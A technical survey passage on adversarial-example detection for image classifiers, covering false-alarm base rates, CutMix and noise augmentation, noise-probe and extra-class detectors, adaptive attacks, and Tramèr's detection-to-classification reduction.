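Suppose a detector flags 95% of attacked inputs and 5% of clean ones, and one input in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 attacks and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean inputs, so only 1.9% of its alarms are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, and a test with 1,000 clean images is too small to measure a rate that low.

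The same detector looks much better in a test with equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, where 95% of its alarms are correct. Accuracy can also mislead, because a detector that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate when one input in 1,000 is an attack.

### How a test can flatter a detector

Researchers usually test a detector in four steps:

1. Take clean pictures that the classifier gets right.
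2. Attack the classifier with them, and discard the attacks that don't change its answer.
3. Mix the successful attacks with an equal number of clean pictures.
4. Compute a score for every picture, and report the AUROC or the accuracy at one threshold.

The score may be the classifier's confidence, a statistic of its internal activity, or the picture's distance from the training data.

Testing a detector without the clean pictures that the classifier gets wrong removes many likely false alarms, because a classifier is often unsure about those pictures. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured this effect for the detection of unfamiliar pictures. With the network's highest class probability as the score, the AUROC was 90.7% when the network had classified all the normal pictures correctly and 67.7% when it had misclassified them all. GRAM, a detector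 that uses statistics of the activity in many layers, scored 89.7% in both cases. A detector in use can't set aside the pictures its classifier gets wrong, so a confidence-based detector will probably do worse in use than in a test that leaves them out.

Detection rates also depend on the attack. Larger changes are easier to detect, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the perturbation budget. A detector trained and tested on the same attack may have learned traces specific to that attack. For example, FGSM changes almost every pixel value by exactly ε, which BIM and PGD need not do.

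Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024), in *Topological safeguard for evasion attack interpreting the neural networks' behavior*, report high detection rates for all three attacks. Their classifier distinguishes images of breast tissue with cancer from those without. It consists of VGG16, a standard convolutional network, followed by fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer.

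The detector treats the fully connected layers as a graph, with units as nodes and connections as edges. For each picture, it describes every unit by four properties:

- Impact is the unit's activity minus the average activity it receives, after rescaling each layer.
- Influence is 1 for the most active units in a layer, which together account for up to half of the layer's activity, and 0 for the rest.
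- Input proportion is the share of the unit's incoming signals that are not zero.
- Specialisation is how often the unit is among the ten most active in its layer for pictures of a given class.

A graph convolutional network, which combines each node's values with those of its neighbours, classifies the picture as clean or attacked. Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three attacks and a fourth on all three together.

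| Attack used to train and test the detector | Attacked pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 9,489 | 88.3% |
| BIM | 9,378 | 96.9% |
| PGD | 8,087 | 95.7% |
| All three | 26,954 | 92.2% |

Three earlier detectors reached between 68% and 81% on the same attacks. Most of the evidence seems to come from which units are most active. A detector that used only influence had 91.3% accuracy on the combined data, less than one percentage point below the full version.

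Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues used equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures and reported no separate false-alarm rate. If the PGD detector is wrong equally often on both kinds, it flags 4.3% of clean pictures. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct.

They tested each of the first three detectors only on the attack used to train it, and they tested no detector on an attack it hadn't seen in training. They also don't give the perturbation budgets. The number of images differs between attacks, possibly because they kept only the images that fooled the classifier. If so, FGSM succeeded more often than PGD. At equal budgets, that is a sign that PGD wasn't working properly, so the detector may have faced a weak version of it.

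The way Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues split the data may also have improved the detectors' results. Each attack's dataset includes the clean originals, so the combined dataset probably contains many clean pictures two or three times. They do not describe keeping the copies together in the split, so some clean test pictures may also have been in the training set. They also appear to have reported each detector's results from the point in training where its loss on the test pictures was lowest.

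These results are for a classifier whose reported training includes neither noise nor CutMix. Both augmentations change which units are active and how strongly, so a detector built for this classifier might do better or worse on one trained with either augmentation.

### CutMix and unfamiliar pictures

The most direct evidence that CutMix improves any kind of detection comes from out-of-distribution inputs. Yun and colleagues trained a large convolutional network on CIFAR-100 and flagged inputs whose highest class probability was low. Averaged over seven sets of unfamiliar inputs, CutMix raised the AUROC from 87.3% to 94.4%, while Cutout lowered it to 68.7% and Mixup to 49.3%, about chance. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the plain network flagged 26.3% of unfamiliar inputs and the CutMix network flagged 69.0%.

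Two of the seven sets contain only random noise, and they strongly affect the averages. The table separates them from the five sets of photographs.

| Training | Photographs, AUROC | Photographs flagged at 5% false alarms | Noise, AUROC | Noise flagged at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 86.2% | 34.7% | 90.0% | 5.2% |
| Cutout | 84.2% | 26.3% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Mixup | 64.1% | 16.5% | 12.1% | 0% |
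| CutMix | 92.3% | 56.6% | 99.8% | 100% |

CutMix helps on every set, but it helps less on photographs, where it raises the share flagged by 22 points, compared with 43 points over all seven sets. Its AUROC gain on the individual photograph sets ranges from 3.5 to 7.9 points. Without the noise sets, Mixup's average would be well above chance. On one noise set, Mixup's AUROC is 0.8%, which means the network was more confident about noise than about almost any real picture.

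A detector with a high AUROC can still fail at a low false-alarm rate. On uniform noise, where every pixel value is equally likely, the plain network's AUROC was 89.2%, but at 5% false alarms the detector flagged none of the noise. The network must have been less confident about the noise than about most real pictures, but more confident about it than about the 5% of real pictures it was least sure of. A threshold that spared 95% of real pictures therefore let all the noise through.

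Yun and colleagues conclude that CutMix makes networks less overconfident, while Mixup and Cutout make them more overconfident. Soft labels can't be the whole reason for CutMix's benefit, since Mixup also mixes its labels and did much worse than plain training.

### Training recipes and detectors

Later evidence on a larger dataset is less favourable to CutMix. Krumpl and colleagues collected 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with different methods, including CutMix, Mixup and adversarial training. They ran 21 out-of-distribution detectors on each network, using eight test sets that ranged from objects similar to ImageNet's classes to handwritten digits and artificial images.

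Out-of-distribution detection improved as accuracy on normal pictures rose to 76.2%, the level of the original ResNet-50. Above that level it declined slightly, though the correlation was very weak (−0.08). Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to training methods designed for high accuracy. They found that strong regularisation, including Mixup and CutMix, narrows the range of the network's highest logits and compresses its internal features, so the values for normal and unfamiliar pictures overlap more.

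This appears to contradict the results on CIFAR-100, but the two studies used different datasets, networks and detectors. Yun and colleagues used one confidence-based detector, while Krumpl and colleagues averaged over 21 detectors to reach their general conclusions. The pairing of training method and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone, so CutMix can help one detector and harm another.

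Several of the best-known detectors did best, or nearly so, on the original ResNet-50, probably because researchers developed them on networks trained that way. Some, for example, limit unusually high activity inside the network, and a new training method can change how high that activity normally is. Detectors based on distances between features or on statistics of many layers depended less on the training method. GRAM's AUROC averaged only 1.7 points lower across the 56 networks than on the original. Anyone who adds CutMix to an existing system should therefore retest its detector, because the old threshold, and perhaps the whole method, may no longer suit the network.

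The study also shows that greater robustness to attacks can accompany worse out-of-distribution detection. The networks with below-baseline accuracy were mostly adversarially trained, and they tended to be worse at detecting out-of-distribution images as their accuracy fell.

### Why attacked pictures are harder to flag

Neither study included attacked pictures in its detection tests. Yun and colleagues' FGSM test on ImageNet measured only accuracy.

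An attacked picture is far closer to normal data than the unfamiliar pictures in these tests. An L∞ attack at 8/255 moves a CIFAR picture by at most 1.74 in L2 distance, whereas two unrelated pictures whose colour values typically differ by 0.3 are about 16.6 apart. A detector that recognises unfamiliar pictures may well miss attacked ones.

The attacker also changes the outputs that the detector uses. PGD keeps lowering the probability of the true class for as long as its steps and budget allow, which often raises the probability of a wrong class once the prediction has changed. Zantedeschi and colleagues noted in 2017 that networks misclassify adversarial examples with high confidence, as if they were ordinary inputs. The out-of-distribution tests, by contrast, used noise and photographs that were not chosen to make the network confident.

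In the two-class linear classifier from earlier sections, a clean picture with a score of 0.9 gets a confidence of 0.71. An attack at 8/255 moves the score to −0.06, and the classifier chooses the wrong class with a confidence of only 0.52, which a detector could easily flag. An attack at 16/255 moves the score to −1.03, and the confidence in the wrong class rises to 0.74. This is higher than the clean picture's confidence, so any threshold that flags the attacked picture also flags the clean one.

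Softer labels don't necessarily improve detection. If their only effect is to halve all the weights, the confidence falls to 0.61 for the clean picture and 0.63 for the one attacked at 16/255. The order stays the same, so in a two-class problem the AUROC doesn't change. To improve detection, CutMix would have to lower the confidence on attacked pictures more than on clean ones. Its results on unfamiliar photographs don't show that it does.

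Noise training has a slightly better theoretical case than CutMix for aiding detection. If it moves the boundary farther from clean pictures, an attack with a fixed budget ends less far past the boundary, where confidence is lower. But the training also lowers confidence on some clean pictures, and at ordinary budgets noise moves the boundary too little to make a large difference.

A strong attack can be harder to detect from the classifier's confidence but easier from other evidence. The topological detector was more accurate on BIM and PGD than on FGSM, perhaps because their extra steps pushed the units into a more unusual state. An attacker who knows which evidence the detector uses can adjust the attack accordingly.

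### Distance from the training set

Zantedeschi and colleagues claimed that noise training makes attacks detectable because the attacker has to change the picture much more to fool the network. In some of their examples, the change made the digit unrecognisable.

One study ran a white-box FGSM test with no fixed budget and computed the Euclidean distance from each attacked picture to the nearest training picture. It suggested that this distance could also be used to detect attacks.

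| Training | Average distance to the nearest training picture |
|---|---|
| Plain | 3.90 |
| Label smoothing | 3.18 |
| FGSM adversarial training | 4.33 |
| Gaussian noise | 10.36 |
| Gaussian noise, with a cap on each unit's output | 9.31 |

Noise training increased the distance far more than one-step adversarial training did. Label smoothing reduced it, which suggests that the soft labels CutMix also uses would not make attacks easier to detect by this measure.

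However, the increase occurs only when the attacker can make the change as large as necessary. The usual test fixes the budget, so an FGSM change of 8/255 is the same size whichever network it targets. Noise training may then cause more attacks to fail, but it doesn't make the successful ones larger or easier to see.

The distances also share the weakness of that test, which followed only FGSM's direction and may have missed much smaller changes. Zantedeschi and colleagues' figures suggest that FGSM never changed the predicted class for many pictures. The plain network kept 52% accuracy and the noise-trained one 74%, although an attack that continues until the prediction changes should reduce accuracy to almost zero.

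A larger average distance is also not enough to detect attacked inputs. Zantedeschi and colleagues give no threshold, detection rate or false-alarm rate. They don't give a comparable distance for clean test pictures either, so readers can't tell whether 10.36 is unusual.

At ordinary attack budgets, the distance to the nearest training picture is unlikely to be much help in detecting attacks. Suppose a clean CIFAR-10 test picture is 8 away from its nearest training picture, and the attack moves it by 1.74 in an unrelated direction. By Pythagoras, the new distance is √(8² + 1.74²) ≈ 8.19, an increase of about 2%. The distance probably varies much more than that among clean pictures. Harmless grain with σ = 0.05 would raise it to about 8.47, so the detector would flag a noisy photograph before an attacked one.

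People might notice the large changes in the 2017 examples, but this protects a system only if someone looks at the images. An automatic classifier still misclassifies a digit that has become unrecognisable, unless a separate rule rejects it.

### Comparing augmented classifiers directly

None of these four studies measures how well a detector finds FGSM, BIM and PGD inputs on a network trained with Gaussian noise or CutMix, so they provide no sound evidence that either augmentation helps detect such inputs.

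A direct test would train the same network with Gaussian noise, with CutMix and with neither, then attack each version with the same budgets. It would set each detector's threshold on clean images, including those the classifier gets wrong, and report the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate. The test should include at least one attack that was not used to develop the detector.

The test would also have to include failed attacks, because discarding them can rank the networks wrongly. Suppose PGD fools the plain network on 95% of pictures and the detector flags 80% of those successes. Then 19% of all attacks succeed undetected. If PGD fools the augmented network on only 60% of pictures and the detector flags 70% of those successes, 18% succeed undetected. The augmented network has the lower detection rate, but slightly fewer attacks get past both the network and the detector.

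## Detectors built on noise or image mixing

Besides reading the outputs of a classifier trained with augmentation, some detectors add noise to the input image and check how those outputs change. Others learn from mixed images what an attacked image looks like.

### Noise as a probe

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, add noise to an image to see which way the classifier's scores move. They expect the noise to partly undo an attack, so that the scores of an attacked image move back towards its true class, while those of a clean image move in no particular direction.

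Suppose the classifier assigns picture x to class y. For every other class k, the detector takes the difference between the two logits,

D_k(x) = z_k(x) − z_y(x)

and measures its average change under noise η:

G_k(x) = E[D_k(x + η) − D_k(x)]

Some pairs of classes move more than others, so the detector compares G_k with its mean μ and standard deviation s for clean training pictures with the same pair of classes. It flags the picture if, for any k,

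(G_k(x) − μ) / s ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold for that pair. For example, suppose noise moves clean cat pictures towards "dog" by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If it moves a new "cat" picture towards "dog" by 1.7, the standardised change is 5. With a threshold of 3, the detector flags the picture and can also suggest that it really shows a dog.

This test would be useless on a linear classifier, where the noise averages out and G_k is zero for every picture. For small Gaussian noise, the second-order expansion used earlier gives

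G_k(x) ≈ (σ²/2) · tr(H)

where H now holds the second derivatives of D_k. The detector therefore measures curvature. It works if the attacker has found a narrow dip in the score of the true class, so that random movement tends to lead out of it.

Roth and colleagues found some support for this picture. Attacked images were slightly farther from the nearest boundary than clean ones, with an average L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27, so the detector was not just flagging images near a boundary. Noise raised the probability of the true class faster than that of any other class, but never enough to make it the most likely, so adding noise alone would not have corrected the answer.

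They used uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli noise at several strengths, with 256 noisy copies for each, and took a majority vote. They ran PGD for 20 steps, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet. For the informed attack, they used expectation over transformation, averaging over 100 noisy copies.

| Classifier | Attack | Clean pictures flagged | Attacked pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
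| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| 7-layer network, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| 7-layer network, CIFAR-10 | C&W (L2) | 4.8% | 91.6% |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | PGD | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Informed PGD | 4.5% | 71.4% |
| 7-layer network, CIFAR-10 | Informed PGD | 2.8% | 75.5% |

On the Wide ResNet, the share of attacked pictures that escape detection rises from 0.9% to 28.6% when the attacker plans for the noise, even though the detector also flags far more clean pictures. These figures, from Roth and colleagues' own paper, contradict their claim that an attacker who knows about the detector can't evade it.

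### Two tests that conflict for the attacker

In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) combined a noise test with a second test meant to catch attackers who prepare for the noise. They assumed that random noise rarely changes the classifier's prediction on an ordinary photograph, but that a gradient attack can change it within a few steps.

Their noise test adds up the absolute changes in the class probabilities p,

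Δ = ‖p(x) − p(x + η)‖₁,  η ~ N(0, σ²)

and flags the picture if Δ is large. Their step test runs PGD on the incoming picture, counts the steps until the prediction changes, and flags the picture if the count is high. It does this once with a particular wrong class as the target and once with any other class. The detector flags a picture that fails any of these checks.

An attacker can pass the noise test by pushing the picture deeper into the wrong class, but PGD then needs more steps to move it out of that class. Yu and colleagues argue that an attacker who improves on one test therefore does worse on the other.

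The shape of the boundary determines whether the tests really conflict. In the linear classifier from earlier sections, an attack at about 15/255 moves a picture's score from 0.9 to −0.9. The attacked picture is then as stable under noise as the clean one and equally far from the boundary, so neither test can tell them apart. The detector works only if the boundary comes close to clean pictures in a few rare directions and attackers can't find a place in the wrong class where the same is true.

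The detector did well against attackers who did not know about it. On ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), it flagged 97.6% of PGD examples and 98.1% of C&W examples at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Yu and colleagues then designed attacks against all the checks at once and raised the budget to 0.1, which often visibly distorts the picture. The table shows the share of PGD examples made with knowledge of the detector that it flagged on ImageNet at a false-alarm rate of 20%. The "step test" column is for a particular target class.

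| Attacker's learning rate | Noise test alone | Step test alone | Full detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

These results show the conflict, since the step test catches attacks at the settings that evade the noise test, but the conflict is far from complete. At the middle setting, half the attacks evade the full detector, and random flagging with the same false-alarm rate would catch 20% of them. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 400 would be correct. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the worst detection rate falls to 26.4%.

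Detection was worse on CIFAR-10, with worst-case rates of 37.4% at 20% false alarms and 18.7% at 10%. Yu and colleagues note that their CIFAR-10 network tolerated noise only up to σ = 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the ImageNet network, and partly blame a lack of data augmentation. Gaussian augmentation could plausibly help by making the network's answers on clean pictures more stable. But it might also move the decision boundary away from clean pictures, which would make the step test more likely to flag them. Their main experiments do not include a noise-trained network.

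### A class for "none of the above"

A classifier can also have an extra class for attacked pictures. Two master's theses at the US Naval Postgraduate School, both supervised by Armon Barton, use mixed images to train such a class. They build on Barton's PadNet, which fills the space between the ordinary classes with a "padding" class, whose training examples can be clean pictures with added Gaussian noise. PadNet learns to put a noisy picture of a dog in the padding class, whereas a network trained with Gaussian augmentation learns to label it as a dog.

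Andrianopoulos (2023), in *Exploring Neural Network Defenses with Adversarial Mixup*, blends each CIFAR-10 picture x with an attacked copy of itself, x′, and adds noise n:

x̃ = a·x + (1 − a)·x′ + n,  n ~ N(0, 0.1)

The weight a is 0.5 in one version and a random number between 0.2 and 0.8 in the other. Every blend gets the label "none of the above". He called the method AdvMix and trained nine networks with it, using FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, Square Attack, C&W or JSMA to make the attacked copies.

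The noise may matter more than the attack in these blends. With a budget of 8/255 and a = 0.5, the blend is at most 0.87 from the clean picture in L2 distance before the noise is added. If the noise is independent for each colour value and has a standard deviation of 0.1, it adds a distance of about 5.5. The network may therefore learn to treat any noisy picture as an attack, and the evaluation does not include harmless noisy pictures.

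Kallis (2023), in *Detecting and Defending Against Different Families of Adversarial Example Attacks*, blends each clean picture with three attacked copies, made with C&W, DeepFool and Square Attack:

x̃ = α·x + ((1 − α)/3)·(x′₁ + x′₂ + x′₃)

He calls this 3-Mix and also tried a version with random weights for the three copies. He wanted a class that covers several kinds of attack, including some not used in training.

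In both theses, an attack succeeds if the network gives a wrong ordinary class, and is detected if the network answers "none of the above". Each attack used about 100 pictures. The averages for AdvMix and the plain network cover eight attacks with up to ten iterations, and those for Kallis's networks cover nine attacks including AutoAttack. None of these averages includes JSMA, which could change up to 10% of the colour values in these tests.

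| Network | Clean accuracy | Average attack success | AutoAttack success | JSMA success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91% | 68.5% | 96% | 96% |
| AdvMix, lowest average attack success | 91% | 5.3% | 60% | 69% |
| AdvMix, highest clean accuracy | 95% | 21.6% | 86% | 67% |
| 3-Mix, equal weights | 87% | 1.6% | 0% | 65% |
| 3-Mix, random weights | 89% | 2.3% | 0% | 94% |
| Attacked patches, mixed labels | 88% | 31.3% | 96% | 92% |
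| Attacked patches, single label | 83% | 34.4% | 11% | 96% |

Kallis gives an average of 9.6% for 3-Mix with equal weights, but his individual results average 1.6%, the figure in the table.

Averages over attacks make a defence look better than it is, because an attacker can use whichever attack works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends taking the most successful attack for each picture, then averaging over pictures. The best AdvMix network averages 5.3% across attacks, but AutoAttack fools it on 60% of pictures. The 3-Mix networks resist AutoAttack but not JSMA, which changes a few values by a lot and was not used to train them.

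Some of the attacks also seem to have been faulty. PGD fooled the plain network on only 11% of pictures with ten iterations and 15% with 1,000. Roth and colleagues used the same budget of about 8/255 and reduced a plain CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 2.6%. Auto-PGD succeeded 3% of the time against an ordinary Mixup network that Kallis tested for comparison, but AutoAttack, which includes versions of Auto-PGD, succeeded 100% of the time. Low success rates for PGD and Auto-PGD in these theses are therefore weak evidence of a good defence.

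The attacks had access to the defended network, including the output for the extra class, but none of those listed in either evaluation was designed to avoid that class. An ordinary untargeted attack is designed only to stop the network from predicting the true class. Under PGD, both 3-Mix networks had a robust accuracy of 0% and an attack success rate of 0%, so every attacked picture ended up in "none of the above". This met the attack's objective, which did not require moving pictures into another ordinary class. These results show how the detector performs against an attacker who ignores it.

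AdvMix and 3-Mix also provide little evidence about CutMix. CutMix combines clean photographs from two classes and divides the label between them, whereas AdvMix and 3-Mix combine a picture with attacked copies of itself and give the whole label to an extra class. Because they need attacks to make their training data, they are closer to adversarial training and take more computation than CutMix.

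Kallis's patch method is closer to CutMix. It takes a clean and an attacked version of the same picture and pastes a salient rectangle from one into the other. The label is either "none of the above" or a mixture of that and the true class. Both patch networks did much worse on average than the 3-Mix networks, which used blends of whole pictures. However, each 3-Mix blend also combined three attacks, while each patched picture used one.

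### Attackers who know about the detector

Six years before the theses, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested a detector with an extra class against an attacker who knew about it. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues had trained that class on attacked images without blending them. On MNIST, the detector caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the complete network and aimed for an ordinary wrong class, they succeeded every time. The average L2 distance they needed rose from 2.05 to 2.26, or about 10%.

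On CIFAR-10, the detector did badly even against an attacker unaware of it, flagging 40% of clean pictures in order to catch 70% of attacks. Grosse and colleagues had not claimed that it worked on that dataset. Blending might make the extra class harder for attackers to avoid, but the theses contain no test of this.

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors in all, taken from seven papers. Three used a second network to recognise attacked pictures, and the others relied on statistics of the pictures or the network, or on blurring and randomisation. Each detector faced up to three kinds of attacker:

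- An unaware attacker targets the classifier and doesn't know that a detector exists. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective against a strong attack of this kind than their inventors had believed.
- A fully informed attacker knows the detector and its parameters. This attacker defeated all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.
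- A partly informed attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but has no access to the finished version. Such an attacker can train a similar detector, attack that and transfer the results. This also worked, so keeping the parameters secret is not enough.

They also found that an informed attack can fail because it is poorly designed. A detector often looked much more robust than it was when the attack used the most obvious loss function. One failed informed attack is therefore weak evidence that a detector is robust.

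The noise-probe detectors are examples of this problem. Their inventors had tested both against informed attackers, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* circumvented both in 2020, as part of its study of thirteen defences. The 71.4% and 49% detection rates from the earlier tests were therefore too high. No single strategy was enough for all thirteen defences, and the study concludes that adaptive attacks can't be automated because each one has to fit the defence.

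*Beware the Black-Box (2020)* summarises the main criticism of the test by Roth and colleagues, which is that the test is built around certain adversarial examples and assumes it will also work on all the others. The scores of ordinary PGD examples do shift recognisably under noise, but this is a property of the examples PGD finds. An attacker can look within the same budget for others that behave more like clean images.

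### What a good detector would imply

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at ε/2. Robust detection is therefore closer in difficulty to robust classification than it seems.

Here the detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on a clean picture x if it classifies x correctly and, for every picture within ε of x, either gives the correct class or rejects. The new classifier handles an incoming picture x′ as follows:

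1. Run the detector on x′. If it gives a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects x′, search all pictures within ε/2 of x′ for one that it does not reject, and return the class it gives to that picture.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x′. The search in step 2 will succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different picture, but that picture is also within ε/2 of x′, and so within ε of x. The detector is robust at that distance, so it gives the correct class for any picture it accepts.

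The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that detects a given number of errors can correct half as many. The proof works for any distance measure, including L∞ and L2. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε, although that detector rejects some clean pictures.

Nobody could run this classifier in practice, because searching every picture within ε/2 is infeasible for a deep network, but the proof helps check whether a detector's claimed accuracy is plausible. If a detector has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, then a classifier with 90% at 4/255 exists. The best known classifier at 4/255 without outside data had about 79% at the time, so the detector's claim deserves as much doubt as a claim to have raised that record by 11 points at once.

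Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. None of their papers claimed such a breakthrough, and later tests completely broke many of the detectors.

The results of Roth and colleagues show how the check works. Their Wide ResNet misclassified 3.8% of clean pictures, and the detector flagged another 0.2% of them and missed 0.9% of PGD examples. That leaves a robust accuracy of about 95% at 8/255, which implies an improbable 95% for a classifier at 4/255. The same calculation for their informed attack gives about 63%, which is unsurprising. But that figure also proved too high, so passing the check doesn't show that a claim is true.

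The check does not prove that a surprising claim is false either. A defender could accept that the detector implies an extraordinary classifier, but argue that the classifier is extraordinary only because it may use unlimited computation. Tramèr answers that researchers know of no way to gain robustness by using extra computation like this. The evidence suggests that a shortage of training data limits robustness more, and the construction needs no more data than the original detector. This answer is a judgement about the field today, and a new method could overturn it.

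### Raising the attacker's cost

A detector can be useful without stopping every attacker. Yu and colleagues argue this for their own method, claiming only that it makes informed attacks harder, not that it is immune to them. Many attackers may not know that a detector exists, and the noise-probe detectors caught nearly all such uninformed attacks at ordinary budgets.

In tests, however, detectors have often made evasion only slightly harder for attackers who know about them. The detectors with an extra class or a second network that Carlini and Wagner attacked increased the change to an image needed for evasion by about 10% on MNIST and less than 5% on CIFAR-10. Detection can also be slow. The detector of Yu and colleagues took about five seconds for each clean picture, mostly because it runs an attack on every input. Once someone has worked out how to evade a detector, others can reuse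 the method, while the defender still has to run the detector on every picture.

A more ambitious response is to train the detector against informed attackers from the start. As in adversarial training, the program computes attacks against the current classifier and detector together, then updates both to resist them. The theses did not go this far. One of Andrianopoulos's nine networks trained partly on one-step PGD attacks that tried to avoid the extra class, but neither thesis lists such an attack in its evaluation. An outside tester still has to look for stronger attacks than those used in training, and the link between detection and classification still applies.

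Certified detectors come with a proof, so they avoid the dispute over attacks. Tramèr compared one from 2021 with the detector his construction would produce from the best certified classifier. On CIFAR-10, their provable error rates differed by at most 3 percentage points. Detectors can therefore withstand fully informed attackers, but the best provable results roughly matched what certified classifiers already achieved at half the perturbation budget.
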